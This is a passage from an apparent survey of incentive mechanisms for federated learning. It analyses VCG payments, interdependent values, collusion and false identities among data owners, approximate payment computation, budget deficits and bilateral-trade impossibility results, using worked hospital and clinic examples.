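The assumption is plausible when many owners each have few samples, as with phones, but three hospitals with very different patients could easily violate it. It also compares upper limits on the losses, which, as Zhang and colleagues point out, don't determine which actual loss is larger. They argue that owners may rely on these limits anyway, because an owner doesn't know its true data distribution. An owner with a good estimate of how well it would do alone might still refuse to join.

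VCG's guarantee of truthful reporting is weaker in real training. Honest reporting is only approximately an owner's best strategy, and only with high probability and if the other owners follow the protocol. The proofs also require strongly convex losses, which are bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. Ridge regression and regularised logistic regression have such losses, but deep neural networks don't.

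The weighted payment works because an honest update reflects what its owner wants from the model. This does not hold when the server buys updates from phone users who never use the model, since a random update serves them as well as a careful one. The server then has to check updates the same way it checks data.

### Information that changes another owner's value

The assumption of private values often fails in a federation, because one owner may know things that affect what the model is worth to another. Suppose clinic A can supply records for a model that clinic B will use. The records are worth 40 to B if A kept them carefully and 5 if it kept them carelessly. Only A knows how carefully it kept them and what it would cost to supply them. That cost could be anything from 0 to 50 and doesn't depend on how careful A was.

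To maximise the surplus, A should supply careful records whenever its cost is below 40, and careless ones only when its cost is below 5. Under any payment rule, A will supply if its cost is below the difference between the best payment it can get for supplying and the best it can get for staying out. That difference is the same for careful and careless records, so it can't be both 40 and 5. The VCG payment would be the value that B is supposed to receive, so A would always claim that its records were careful.

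Jehiel and Moldovanu (2001) proved a far more general result in *Efficient Design with Interdependent Valuations*. If owners have several pieces of private information that affect one another's values, no rule both maximises surplus and makes honesty an equilibrium, except in special cases such as private values or a certain kind of symmetry. This holds even if the server has unlimited money and honesty has to be each owner's best choice only when the others are honest. In an auction example from Jehiel and Moldovanu's 1999 working paper, each bidder's information has a part that matters only to that bidder and a part that matters to both. No rule can achieve the maximum surplus in that example, however slightly one bidder's information affects the other's value.

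Efficient rules can exist when each owner's private information is a single number and values respond to it in a suitably regular way. Even then, the guarantee is weaker than in the original auction. Chung and Ely (2019) note in *Efficient and Dominance Solvable Auctions with Interdependent Valuations* that generalisations of the Vickrey auction to this setting usually lack dominant strategies and have many inefficient equilibria besides the truthful one. But data owners tend to have more than one piece of private information, such as the cost of supplying data, its quality, and how much a stronger rival would hurt them. A server that can verify quality removes one of these, which would be enough in the example of the two clinics.

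The server can also delay payments until the owners see what the outcome is worth to them. Mezzetti (2004), in *Mechanism Design with Interdependent Valuations*, showed that an efficient rule exists under this arrangement. Clinic B would use the model, find that the records were worth 5, and report this, and A would receive 5. A would therefore supply careless records only if its cost was below 5. This suits federated learning quite well, because users discover how good a model is.

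However, B's second report affects A's payment but not its own, so B gains nothing by reporting carefully, and if B competes with A, it might prefer to report 5 when the truth is 40. Kunimoto and Zhang (2020), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade with Interdependent Values*, also show a problem with participation. They give an example of trade between two parties in which this two-stage scheme is truthful and efficient but never guarantees that both want to take part.

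Chen and colleagues study competing firms. Each firm's earnings depend on the quality of every firm's model, so a firm that stays out of the federation may still suffer when its rivals' models improve. The platform verifies data, so firms can hide data but not invent it. Each firm pays the difference between what it earns as a member and what it would have earned by staying out, calculated from the data it reported. Chen and colleagues call this the maximal exploitation payment because firms would leave if charged more.

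To see why a firm wouldn't hide data, suppose its own data would give it a model worth 20 and the shared model is worth 50 to it. It pays 30 and ends up with 20. If it hides some data and seems able to build only a model worth 12, the shared model might be worth 45, so the firm pays 33 and ends up with 12. This result holds only if each firm's earnings are the sum of two parts, one depending on its own model and the other on its rivals' models. In simulations with random effects between firms, the platform sometimes collected more than the firms' combined value from the models, because firms paid to avoid falling behind their rivals.

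When rivals' models affect earnings in more complicated ways, there may be no rule that is truthful, voluntary, efficient and weakly budget-balanced. Chen and colleagues searched by computer for such rules in a market of two firms and found none when better models only moved customers from one firm to the other. When better models also made the market grow, such rules existed as long as the firms' datasets were not too unequal, and faster growth allowed more inequality. Without competition, giving everyone the best model for free is enough to make honesty optimal.

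### Collusion and false identities

Hospitals A and B together receive 70 instead of 60 when they report as one owner, because their datasets are substitutes. The best surplus falls by 20 if only A leaves and by 10 if only B leaves, since the remaining hospital makes up for part of the loss. It falls by 40 if both leave, and the merged hospital's payment includes the full 40. If all three hospitals merged, the server would have no other supplier and would have to pay them its entire revenue of 130.

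Colluders can gain without a formal merger. *A Cooperative Approach to Collusion in Auctions* (Bachrach, Zadimoghaddam and Key, 2011) studies VCG auctions in which bidders know one another's valuations and can make binding agreements. When an auctioneer sells identical items and each extra item is worth less to a bidder than the one before, the colluders' best plan is to have one member bid for the whole group while the rest bid zero. They receive the same items for less money, at the auctioneer's expense, and can always split the savings so that no subgroup would want to leave. One such split is the Shapley value, which is fair to the colluders.

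Collusion can harm buyers even more. Bachrach and colleagues consider a buyer that needs a route through a network and pays the owners of the links it uses. If every possible route includes a link the cartel owns, the cartel can obtain any price it wants. Suppose a server must have data from either X or Y. If X claims a cost of 1,000, VCG pays Y 1,000, and the two share the money. A server that can abandon the project is safer, because VCG then never pays an owner more than the revenue that owner makes possible.

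*Collusion in VCG Path Procurement Auctions* (Bachrach, Key and Zadimoghaddam, 2010) shows that some cartels of link owners have no stable way to divide their gains. It also shows that calculating how much a cartel can gain is NP-complete, so no known method does it quickly for every large network. Neither problem arises in simpler cases, such as when all the colluders own links on the cheapest route. I would not expect these problems to stop three hospitals from colluding.

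One owner can also pretend to be several. This is profitable when datasets are complements, meaning each is worth more when the others are present. Suppose the model earns 130 with all three hospitals' data and nothing otherwise. The best surplus is still 75, but it falls to zero if any hospital leaves, so each hospital has a marginal contribution of 75. C receives 100, which covers its cost of 25 and leaves a gain of 75.

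Now C registers as two hospitals, each with half of its scans and a cost of 12.5. The model needs both halves, so the server calculates a marginal contribution of 75 for each and pays each 87.5. C collects 175 for the same data and its gain doubles to 150. A third identity would bring the gain to 225. If the three real hospitals also claim costs of zero, the server pays each of them 130, or 390 in all, compared with 280 when they report honestly.

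When data are substitutes, splitting usually lowers an owner's total payment. In the original example, where C's data adds 30 to revenue, suppose that whichever half of its scans is counted first adds 17 and the other half adds 13. If C poses as two owners, each is paid only the 13 that its half adds to all the other data, so C receives 26 instead of 30. The server therefore has to guard against merging when data are substitutes and splitting when they are complements, and it may not know beforehand which is the case.

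Splitting is a more serious threat when identities are easy to create. Hospitals that sign contracts under their legal names would find it hard to invent another hospital, but someone with several old phones can register each as a separate owner. False identities also undermine the comparison of one owner's data with the others'. The Cramér-von Mises payment makes honesty an equilibrium when the rest of the pool is genuine, but an owner that controls most of the pool can submit similar fabricated data under every name and make the honest owners' data look wrong.

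## Computing the payments exactly, approximately and under noise

Even if every owner reports honestly, the server has to compute the payments. With K owners, the VCG rule needs K + 1 optimisations. One includes every owner and decides who takes part, and each of the others leaves out one owner to set that owner's payment. That means four optimisations for three hospitals and 1,001 for a thousand phones.

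Each optimisation can take a lot of computation, because the server may not know what a group of datasets is worth until it has trained a model on them. If the three hospitals had not come with a table of revenues, finding the best surplus without hospital A could have meant training new models on the data of B and C. *Private and Robust Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (2026) describes a score that needs no extra training, which compares the combined model with the same model minus one owner's update. But B and C computed their latest updates from a model that A's earlier updates had already changed, so the score doesn't measure how well they would have done without A.

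Because honesty is the best reply for any h(i), errors in the calculation without owner i don't give i a reason to lie, as long as that calculation leaves out i's report. Suppose that, without A, the server overlooks the pair of B and C and finds only B, with a surplus of 40 instead of 55. It then pays A 75 − 40 + 10 = 45 instead of 30. A is overpaid by 15 but still has no reason to lie. Errors in the first optimisation, which chooses the group, do far more damage.

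### Leaving out one owner at a time

Zhang and colleagues use a weighted VCG payment that charges each owner for the loss it causes the others. They found two ways to avoid training K extra models from scratch.

To compute an owner's payment, one method starts from the finished shared model and has the other owners continue training it without that owner. At each step, they send the server their gradients, which are lists of numbers that measure how their losses would change if the model changed slightly. The server multiplies these gradients by the change in the model to estimate how much the others' losses fell, then adds up the estimates from all the steps to get the payment.

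In the example of the three owners whose data point to 0, 0 and 6, the shared estimate is 2 and owner 3's exact payment is 8. Without owner 3, the estimate moves from 2 towards 0. The estimated falls in the others' losses add up to about 10.7 if each step covers half the remaining distance, and about 8.4 if each step covers a tenth. Smaller steps give a more accurate payment but take more rounds.

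Large federations make this easier, because each owner has less influence on the shared model. Zhang and colleagues prove that, when all K owners have equal weight, the gap between the models with and without one owner is at most a constant divided by K. The server therefore starts closer to the model it needs to compute for each payment. For a given accuracy, the total number of extra steps for all K payments stays below a fixed limit however large K becomes, although each step still requires messages from nearly every owner. In a large enough federation, the server can skip these steps, because an honest owner barely changes the model and a payment of zero is accurate enough. If an owner has dragged the model away from what the others want, the others' combined gradient will be large, and the server continues calculating.

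The other method is for servers that add random noise to the gradients to protect privacy. With noise, the number of steps per payment no longer falls as the federation grows. Zhang and colleagues therefore divide the owners at random into clusters, train one model without each cluster, and use it to calculate the payments of that cluster's members. For a given accuracy, the number of clusters grows with the square root of K, so a federation with a hundred times as many owners needs only ten times as many extra models. Clustering gives nobody a new reason to lie, because a cluster's members can't influence the model trained without them. It slightly reduces the server's income, because the model trained without a member's whole cluster suits the other owners no better than one trained without that member alone, so the member appears to have caused a little less harm.

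A rougher shortcut is to leave out only a random sample of participants. *When Individually Calibrated Models Become Collectively Miscalibrated* (2026) tried this with 5 to 20 participants on a network-intrusion dataset. Even with a single exclusion, the false-negative rate differed from the exact calculation's by less than 0.005. The test measured prediction errors, so it doesn't show whether participants would still report honestly.

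Some problems have a structure that lets all the payments be computed together with little computation. In *Inference Auctions* (2026), users bid on requests that a server arranges in a tree. Removing one user's bids changes the schedule only at the branching points that lead to that user's requests, so the server can store these local effects and add them up instead of rebuilding the schedule for every user. Federated learning seldom has such a structure, because removing one owner can change every parameter in the model.

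### When the server can't find the best group

Suppose a server can take 10 units of data. A offers 6 units with a surplus of 7, while B and C each offer 5 units with a surplus of 5. The best choice is B and C, with a total surplus of 10. With hundreds of owners, the best group would be hard to find, so the server uses a quick rule: it ranks owners by surplus per unit and accepts each one that still fits. A ranks first, at 7/6, and its 6 units leave no room for B or C, so the total surplus is only 7.

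If the server applies the VCG formula to this quick rule, B receives nothing for reporting its true cost. If B understates its cost by 1.5, its reported surplus is 6.5, the highest per unit, and the rule picks B and C. Their total reported surplus is 11.5. Without B, the rule would pick A, for a surplus of 7. B's payment is therefore its reported cost plus 4.5, or 3 more than its true cost.

B's lie raised the group's surplus from 7 to 10. But if C's surplus were 1 instead of 5, the same lie would replace A's 7 with a total of 6, and B would lose 1. So honesty is no longer always best, and B has to guess what the others are offering to judge whether lying is profitable. An honest winner can also lose money. With honest reports, the rule yields a surplus of 7 with A and 10 without it, so the formula pays A 3 less than its cost.

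Nisan and Ronen (2011), in *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms*, showed that this problem is almost universal when an auctioneer plugs a quick algorithm into the VCG formula. In auctions of several items, where bidders can value any combination, the resulting mechanism is truthful essentially only if the algorithm finds the best outcome within some restricted set. For example, a server could draw up a short list of groups before seeing any reports and always choose the best group on the list. If the list contained only single owners, the server would choose A, which would gain 7 − 5 = 2, and nobody would have a reason to lie. However, the server would lose a surplus of 3 by ignoring B and C together. Nisan and Ronen prove that such restrictions always produce some absurd outcomes in these auctions, such as an item that only one bidder wants going to somebody else or to nobody.

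The result is worse for a buyer that has to complete a task at the lowest cost. Suppose a server must have data from either X, whose cost is 10, or Y, whose cost is 12, and its algorithm mistakenly chooses Y. Under the VCG formula, Y's gain is a fixed amount minus the total cost of the server's choice, so Y would gain 2 more if the server switched to X. If claiming a cost of 1,000 caused that switch, Y would claim 1,000. To keep Y honest, the server must therefore stay with Y whatever cost it claims, even if Y's cost really is 1,000. Nisan and Ronen prove that for a wide class of such problems, a truthful mechanism that uses the VCG formula is either optimal or can do arbitrarily badly. Their theorem assumes that costs have no upper limit and that the buyer can't abandon the task.

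Their remedy relies on the fact that owners lie only to steer the algorithm to a better outcome. In the *second chance mechanism*, owners report their true costs and can also ask the server to run the algorithm on different figures. B could report honestly and suggest a run in which its surplus is 6.5. The server would find B and C, check them against the real reports and adopt them because 10 exceeds 7. B would gain the same 3 as it did by lying. Honesty is then the sensible choice for an owner that can ask the server to test every lie it has thought of. This is weaker than dominance, since an owner might still discover a profitable lie that it had not thought to suggest.

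### Auctions that drop the VCG formula

A server can also keep the quick rule and change the payments. If lowering a claim never causes an owner to lose its place, the server can pay each winner the highest cost it could have claimed and still won. In the example, A wins as long as its surplus per unit is above 1, so it could have claimed 1 more than its true cost. The server pays A that higher cost, and A gains 1. To displace A, B would have to claim a cost low enough to make its surplus appear to be above 5.83. The server would then pay B the cost that corresponds to 5.83, which is 0.83 less than its true cost, so B would lose by lying. Honesty is again a dominant strategy, but the surplus stays at 7. The method works because each owner's private information is a single number.

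Several auctions for phones use a truthful approximation instead of the exact optimum. *Toward an Automated Auction Framework for Wireless Federated Learning Services Market* (2019) is an early example, for data owners on wireless networks. *A Truthful Procurement Auction for Incentivizing Heterogeneous Clients in Federated Learning* (Zhou, Pang and colleagues, 2021) added phones that are available only at certain times. Each phone's bid gives a price, a period of availability, the number of rounds it can manage and how accurately it will train. The server needs a fixed number of phones in every round, and the least accurate phone it accepts determines how many rounds the training takes. Choosing the cheapest combination of bids is NP-hard even in a simplified version of the problem.

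For each possible number of rounds, the server repeatedly accepts the bid that fills empty places at the lowest average cost, and it pays the winners using the highest-winning-claim principle. It then chooses the number of rounds with the lowest total cost, which in simulations was less than 1.3 times the minimum. This last step looks like a weak point, because a phone's claim can also affect which number of rounds seems cheapest. If the payments ignore this, a phone that would lose with an honest bid might understate its cost so that the server chooses a number of rounds at which the phone wins, and receive more than it spent.

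More recent work tries to make the optimisation easier. *Long-Term Client Selection for Federated Learning with Non-IID Data* (2025) also has the server decide how much training each phone does and how much bandwidth it gets, subject to a limit on total bandwidth. The problem is harder to solve because these variables are multiplied together, but the paper rewrites it in an equivalent convex form that standard methods can handle.

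### Buying the cheapest sufficient data

The difficulty is similar when the server decides how many examples each owner should supply. Procaccia and colleagues prove that finding the cheapest contributions that give every owner an accurate enough model is NP-hard. Even with one owner, checking whether a given number of examples is enough is NP-hard as the number of candidate models grows.

Their approximation starts from pairs of candidate models. Suppose two models give different answers on 10% of Alice's cases and 1% of Bob's. To tell them apart, the training data must include at least one case on which they differ. With m examples from Alice and n from Bob, the chance of having no such case is 0.9^m × 0.99^n. Keeping this below 5% takes 29 examples from Alice, 299 from Bob, or some mixture. Taking logarithms turns the condition into a weighted sum:

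0.105m + 0.010n ≥ 3.0

A linear program can then find the cheapest solution that satisfies such conditions for every relevant pair. Owners need to report only the percentages, not the cases themselves. The server buys more data than necessary, by a factor that grows logarithmically with the number of candidate models. For 1,000 models and a 5% chance of failure, the cost is at most 3.3 times the minimum.

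This slack rules out the VCG formula. Under VCG, Alice's payment falls as Bob's costs rise, so she would like the server to ask him for less. If the server asks for the exact minimum, it cannot ask Bob for less without leaving somebody with an inadequate model. But the linear program's solution may require more from Bob than anyone needs, and Alice might then gain by misreporting her data.

Procaccia and colleagues instead refund each owner's cost and add a constant, which can be negative if the server wants to recover some of the money. They also prove that, under certain conditions, no other payment works. Suppose the server would ask Alice for 30 examples after one report and 31 after another. If either number gives her an adequate model, she cares only about her payment minus her cost. If an example costs 0.01, the payment for 31 must be exactly 0.01 higher than the payment for 30, or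 she would choose whichever report left her with more money. For the same reason, her payment can't depend on how many examples Bob supplies.

The theorem applies to two owners and to payments that depend on an owner's own report only through the resulting contributions. It also requires the approximation to have this kind of slack throughout the range of contributions in question. Procaccia and colleagues show that their linear program can have this slack once each owner supplies at least 2H log H examples, where H is the number of candidate models. For 1,000 models that is about 13,800 examples each, so other truthful payments may exist for smaller federations.

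The scheme also assumes that the server knows what each example costs each owner. Procaccia and colleagues argue that this assumption is natural when a platform posts a price per labelled example or meters computing. It is less natural for hospitals, whose main costs are harder to meter.

### Learning costs and revenue along the way

So far, the server has known how much revenue each group of datasets would bring in, and owners have been able to state their costs in full. In practice an owner may not be able to describe its cost for every possible quantity of data, and the server may see its revenue only through noisy measurements. In the 2024 revision of their paper, Cong and colleagues propose a procedure for this situation called Report-Interpolation-Maximization, which repeats three steps:

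1. **Report.** The server proposes a quantity for each owner. Each owner reports how much one more unit would cost it, and the server measures how much one more unit from each owner would add to revenue.
2. **Interpolation.** The server fits smooth curves to all the reports and measurements so far.
3. **Maximization.** It adjusts the quantities in the direction that raises the surplus, and separately calculates the best quantities according to the fitted curves. The procedure stops when the two agree.

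The curves make the K + 1 problem manageable because the server can use them to calculate the result with each owner left out, without contacting the owners again. Otherwise, it would have to repeat the whole exchange once for each missing owner.

Cong and colleagues simulated 10 owners, with 10% noise in the costs and revenue measurements. Within 50 rounds, the quantities settled close to the true optimum, and the payments were close to the exact VCG payments. However, the test was fairly easy because the procedure assumes that revenue depends on a single weighted total of everyone's data, and the simulated revenue did, rising with the square root of the total. Alice and Bob, who each need the other's rare cases, don't fit this form, because an example from Bob can be worth a lot or nothing depending on what Alice has supplied. In addition, the simulated owners made random errors but never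 tried to manipulate the server.

Cong and colleagues prove that honesty remains a dominant strategy if the fitted curves lead to the true optimum, match the real curves at the quantities the server chooses, and don't overstate an owner's cost anywhere else. They argue that the last condition is likely to hold because fitting a curve to noisy data tends to flatten it, but this isn't guaranteed. The proof also assumes that an owner reports its whole cost curve at once. In practice, the owner makes its reports one at a time, and the early ones influence which quantities the server asks about next.

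*Contextual Procurement Auctions with Bandit Learning* (Chen, Feng and Zhao, 2026) studies this kind of influence. In its model, a buyer purchases from at most one seller in each round and learns what a purchase is worth only by making it. Sellers report their private costs once, at the start. If the buyer already knew the values, it would pay the chosen seller the VCG price. For example, if buying from seller A is worth 0.9 to the buyer and the best alternative has a surplus of 0.4, A receives 0.5.

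When the buyer is still learning, A's price depends on the estimated value of its rivals. A can ask for less at the start and win more often, which leaves the buyer with fewer observations of those rivals. A's claim then affects its own price, which violates an assumption of the VCG proof. Chen, Feng and Zhao point to a gap of this kind in a 2026 proof by Patra and colleagues for an auction that chooses among language model providers.

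The safest solution separates learning from bidding. For a fixed number of rounds, the buyer chooses sellers without looking at their claims and pays each one the highest possible cost. It then freezes its estimates and uses them to set VCG prices. Honest reporting is exactly dominant, but the surplus lost because the buyer has to learn grows roughly as T^(2/3), where T is the number of rounds. Alternatively, the buyer can freeze only the estimates it uses for prices and keep updating those it uses for choosing sellers. The loss then grows only as about √T, but sellers may gain by lying. If the best option in each situation is clearly better than the next, this gain is at most about T^(−1/4) per round on average. Chen, Feng and Zhao prove that no method that bases prices on frozen estimates can keep the loss near √T without leaving sellers a possible gain of about this size.

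The simulations used three sellers in three settings, and each purchase had a value between 0 and 1. The table shows the total surplus lost compared with a buyer that knew everything from the start.

| Rounds | Everything frozen, honest sellers | Only prices frozen, honest sellers | Only prices frozen, strategic sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 712 | 370 | 805 |
| 100,000 | 1,123 | 412 | 651 |
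| 1,000,000 | 5,235 | 528 | 531 |

The second method is far better over a million rounds, where strategic behaviour hardly matters, but over 50,000 rounds strategic sellers eliminate its advantage. However, the figure of 805 is an average over runs that varied widely, and the strategic sellers knew more than real ones would.

A federation is likely to have far fewer rounds than this. With 30 owners and 1,000 rounds, the first method's formula would set aside about 311 rounds for learning, and the server would pay the maximum price in each. The model also has the buyer choose one seller at a time, whereas a server buying data chooses among a vast number of groups. To learn much in the time it has, the server would have to assume a simple formula for revenue, as Cong and colleagues do.

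## When VCG payments fit the budget and when they cannot

A server that has calculated every payment correctly may still be unable to afford them. Each owner's payment is its reported cost plus its marginal contribution, so the payments add up to the owners' total cost plus the sum of their marginal contributions. The revenue equals the same total cost plus the surplus, S*. Subtracting one from the other gives

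total payments − revenue = sum of marginal contributions − S*

The three hospitals have marginal contributions of 20, 10 and 5, and S* is 75. Their sum minus S* is 35 − 75 = −40, so the server keeps 40. If the marginal contributions add up to more than S*, the server needs outside money. This can happen because several owners can get credit for the same part of the surplus.

### Substitutes leave the server with money

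When datasets are substitutes, the payments never exceed the revenue. The proof has four steps:

1. If owner i leaves, the server can always keep the rest of the chosen group. An owner's marginal contribution is therefore at most the revenue lost by removing it from that group, minus its cost. For hospital A, that is 30 − 10 = 20.
2. Adding these limits together, the marginal contributions come to at most the sum of these revenue losses, minus the total cost. For the three hospitals, that is 90 − 55 = 35.
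3. Now suppose the group forms one owner at a time. The first hospital adds 60, the second 40 and the third 30, which together make up the whole revenue of 130. Because returns diminish, an owner adds at least as much at its own place in the order as it would by joining last. The revenue losses in step 2 are what each owner would add by joining last, so they can't add up to more than the revenue.
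4. The marginal contributions therefore add up to at most the revenue minus the total cost, which is S*.

Cong and colleagues prove this in the 2024 revision of their paper, for a version of the rule they call Procurement-VCG. In their model, owners can supply any quantity of data up to a capacity limit. They assume that extra data from one owner adds less revenue when the others supply more. This assumption holds whenever revenue depends on the total amount of data and flattens out as the total grows.

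The server can keep a large share of revenue in such cases. Suppose revenue rises with the square root of the total data, as in the simulations of Cong and colleagues, and each owner supplies only a small part of that data. The server then pays owners, for each unit of data, roughly what the last unit adds to revenue. Under the square-root assumption, this is half the average revenue per unit, so the server pays out about half of what it earns.

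A simulation in the 2020 version fits this estimate. In one test, ten owners with different amounts of data all had a cost of 0.8 per unit. The VCG payments came to 3.1 out of a revenue of about 6.2, which alone would have left the server with half its revenue. But this version of the rule also gave every owner, including those whose data the server had rejected, an extra payment of about 0.35, meant to even out the price per unit of data. The total rose to about 6.6, so the server lost about 0.4. Cong and colleagues describe this as a rare case, in which every owner's cost is high.

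Fixed costs can break the condition even when the datasets themselves are substitutes. Suppose the server must spend 50 on a common data pipeline before any hospital's scans are useful. After this expense, one hospital brings in 10, two bring in 50 and all three bring in 80. The second hospital now adds 40, while the first adds only 10. All three should still take part, for a surplus of 25, and their marginal contributions are still 20, 10 and 5. The server pays them 90 but has only 80, so it loses 10 on a worthwhile project. The organisations that Kuo and colleagues interviewed described such engineering work as one of their main burdens, so I would treat the no-deficit result with some caution even for hospitals with similar data.

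The result also concerns the revenue the server expects, which can differ from what it earns. If B and C both passed off worthless scans as real ones, the server would pay out 90 and earn 60. Cong and colleagues estimate revenue by fitting a curve that always rises, but their budget guarantee also requires the fitted revenue to have diminishing returns. Noisy measurements could produce a curve that steepens in places, so a server that uses this method needs to check for that.

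### Complements and deficits

Now return to the case where the model earns 130 with all three hospitals' data and nothing otherwise, so that each hospital's marginal contribution is the whole surplus of 75:

| Hospital | Cost | Marginal contribution | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 75 | 85 |
| B | 20 | 75 | 95 |
| C | 25 | 75 | 100 |
| Total | 55 | 225 | 280 |

The server pays 280 and earns 130, a deficit of 150, which matches the 225 − 75 from the identity. When all n owners are essential, the deficit is n − 1 times the surplus. The server therefore loses more on a project that has a larger surplus or needs more owners.

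This structure is most likely in *vertical federated learning*, where the parties hold different facts about the same people. For example, a bank may know who repaid their loans, a shop may know what those people bought, and a phone company may know how regularly they paid their bills. The bank is essential because the other two have nothing to predict without the repayment records. The shop and the phone company may be substitutes for each other if their records show similar things about a customer.

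The way a federation stores its model can also make owners essential. Cong and colleagues mention platforms such as FATE, an open system from the Chinese bank WeBank, where the finished model consists of encrypted parts and each owner holds one. If one owner leaves, the model may stop working. Owners whose data were interchangeable before training may then be able to demand most of the model's value.

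A spare data owner can prevent the deficit. Suppose any two hospitals earn 130, one alone earns nothing, and a third adds nothing. The server trains with A and B for a surplus of 100. Without A, B and C would produce a surplus of 85, and without B, A and C would produce 95. The server therefore pays A and B 25 each and keeps 80. Returns don't diminish here, since the first hospital adds nothing and the second adds 130. Diminishing returns guarantee that payments fit the budget, but payments can also fit without them if every owner is easy to replace.

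### Using limits on costs

If the server knows an upper limit on an owner's cost, it can pay less than under the pivot rule. Suppose all three hospitals are essential, and everyone knows that no hospital's cost exceeds 40. Even if every hospital's cost were 40, the total would be 120 and the project would still be worth doing. The server can then ignore the reports, always train, and pay each hospital 40. Honesty is a dominant strategy because the reports change nothing, no hospital loses by taking part, and the server keeps 10.

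If the limit is 50, the payments exceed the revenue. A hospital with a cost of 50 should still take part when the other two have their actual costs, so the server must be willing to pay it at least 50. The server can't pay less to a hospital that claims a lower cost, because that hospital would then claim 50. It therefore pays each hospital 50, or 150 in total, and loses 20. The three payments fit the revenue only if the limit is at most 130/3, or about 43.

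The 2020 paper by Cong and colleagues gives the general condition as its Theorem 1. In words, an adjustment to the VCG payments that keeps every owner willing and the server out of deficit exists if and only if

sum over owners of [S* − S*(owner i at its worst)] ≤ S*

for every possible combination of costs and data. "At its worst" means that owner i has the highest cost and the poorest data that the server considers possible, while the others stay as they are. With a limit of 40, replacing A's cost of 10 with 40 lowers the surplus by 30. The same change costs 20 for B and 15 for C, so the sum is 65, within the surplus of 75. With a limit of 50, the sum is 40 + 30 + 25 = 95, which is 20 too much.

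The condition can also hold when owners' data are substitutes. *Optimal Procurement Auction for Cooperative Production of Virtual Products* (2020), a companion paper, derives the same condition for owners with capacity limits. It shows that the condition always holds if cooperation creates synergies and extra data from one owner adds less when others supply more. The 2024 revision drops the synergy assumption, which the four-step proof doesn't need.

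As Cong and colleagues conclude, the budget will hold if the server's prior estimates are accurate enough, because each owner's worst case is then close to the truth. But when the owners are complements, a mistake can lose the project's entire surplus. If the server assumes C's cost is at most 40 when it is really 42, C refuses the payment and the project collapses, although it would have produced a surplus of 130 − 10 − 20 − 42 = 58.

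The 2020 paper trains a neural network to choose adjustments that keep the violations small on average when the condition fails. Its simulations used a square-root revenue function, under which datasets are substitutes and the plain VCG payments already fit the budget. So the simulations don't show how well the network works when datasets are complements.

Theorem 1 requires that the server never run a deficit. A server with many projects might accept losses on some if others covered them, and settle for a rule under which honesty is best only when everyone else is honest. Krishna and Perry (1998), in *Efficient Mechanism Design*, show how much these concessions help. They assume that participants' private values are independent and that the range of possible values has no gaps. Under any honest rule that always picks the best outcome, a participant's expected gain then depends on its private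 information in the same way, apart from a constant. The voluntary rule that costs the server least sets this constant so that the most reluctant type of participant, here a hospital with the highest possible cost, gains nothing on average. A VCG payment can be adjusted to do this, and if it still loses money on average, so does every other honest, efficient and voluntary rule.

Suppose each hospital's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 50, and all three are essential. Training is worthwhile about 99% of the time, so the server earns 128.6 on average. The adjusted VCG payments average 147.1. No change to the payment formula can close this gap of 18.5 while keeping the training decision efficient, the hospitals' reports truthful and their participation voluntary.

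### Paying far more than the data cost

Even a buyer that can afford VCG payments may find them too high. In *Frugal path mechanisms*, Archer and Tardos (2002) studied a buyer that needs a route through a network whose links belong to different owners. They found that VCG payments can exceed the cost of the route by a factor that grows with the number of links, even if another route costs only slightly more.

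The same can happen with data. Suppose a server can buy what it needs from one large supplier for 11, or from 100 clinics that cost 0.1 each and are all needed. The clinics are cheaper, at 10 in total. If any one of them left, the server would have to use the large supplier, which costs 1 more. Each clinic therefore receives 0.1 + 1 = 1.1, and the server pays 110 for data that cost 10, although the large supplier was available for 11. If the data earn 30, the server runs a deficit of 80.

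The server would pay the clinics 11 in total if they merged, or if each had its own rival that could supply the same records for 0.11. The overpayment depends on how the market divides the data, and it can occur without a large gap between the two best options.

Even without VCG, any truthful rule that always buys from one of the two sides will, at some costs, make the buyer pay a premium at least half as large as VCG's. With 100 clinics and a cost gap of 1 between the two sides, that premium is at least 50, compared with 100 under VCG.

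### When users' values are private too

So far we have assumed that the server knows its revenue. In the sharing case, the money comes from users who also have private information, and a rule that gives them a reason to report it truthfully must leave them some of the gains.

Suppose clinic A can supply records at a cost of 10, and the records are worth 40 to clinic B. Under the VCG rule, B pays 10, the lowest value it could have reported and still received the records. A receives 40, the highest cost it could have reported and still supplied them. Whoever runs the exchange must cover the difference of 30. The deficit arises because the clinics are complements, and neither can create any gain without the other. Each clinic's marginal contribution is therefore the whole gain from the trade, 30. VCG gives each clinic a net gain equal to its marginal contribution, so the two gain 60 in total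 from a trade that creates only 30, which leaves a deficit of 30.

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no other rule solves this problem. Suppose one seller and one buyer care only about their expected gains, and their values are independent and can fall anywhere in two overlapping intervals. Then no rule can make the trade happen exactly when the buyer values the item more than the seller does, give both sides a reason to be honest, keep both willing to take part, and work without outside money. This holds even if honesty has to be best for each side only when the other is honest, and each side has to gain only on average given its own value.

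They also calculate the smallest subsidy that would make efficient trade possible. If A's cost and B's value are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 60, the subsidy averages 10 per pair of clinics. The expected gain from trade is also 10, so an outsider would have to contribute, on average, as much as the trade is worth.

The impossibility result depends on the assumptions about the intervals. If A's cost is never above 20 and B's value never below 30, a fixed price of 25 always works. A fixed price can also work if there are gaps between the possible values. In an example from Myerson and Satterthwaite, with the numbers multiplied by ten, the seller's cost is 10 or 40 and the buyer's value is 0 or 30. A price of 20 leads to trade only when the cost is 10 and the value is 30, the only case where trade is worthwhile. But if values throughout the two intervals are possible, however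 unlikely, the impossibility result applies again.

Like the VCG proof, the theorem also assumes that utility is linear in money. Garratt and Pycia, in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, show that two parties can trade efficiently if they are risk-averse enough, or if their willingness to pay changes enough with their wealth. A small clinic with a tight budget might fit these conditions better than a large bank. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* also notes earlier findings that trade becomes nearly efficient when there are many buyers and sellers.

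More users don't help in the same way when they all share one model. Recall the three clinics that value a model at 18, 9 and 7, when it costs 30. Clarke's scheme, with equal cost shares, collected 34, but two clinics lost money. If clinics can refuse to join, the VCG rule charges each one only the part of the cost that the other two values don't cover:

| Clinic's value | The others' values | Payment |
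|---|---|---|
| 18 | 16 | 14 |
| 9 | 25 | 5 |
| 7 | 27 | 3 |

These payments total 22, which is 8 less than the model costs. Krishna and Perry use their result to prove that no efficient and voluntary rule can always cover the cost when a user's value might be as low as zero. They assume that a clinic that stays out gets nothing. If it could still use the model, it would have less reason to pay, and the shortfall could only grow. As with costs, better information helps. If everyone knew that each clinic valued the model at 10 or more, the clinics could always build it and pay 10 each.

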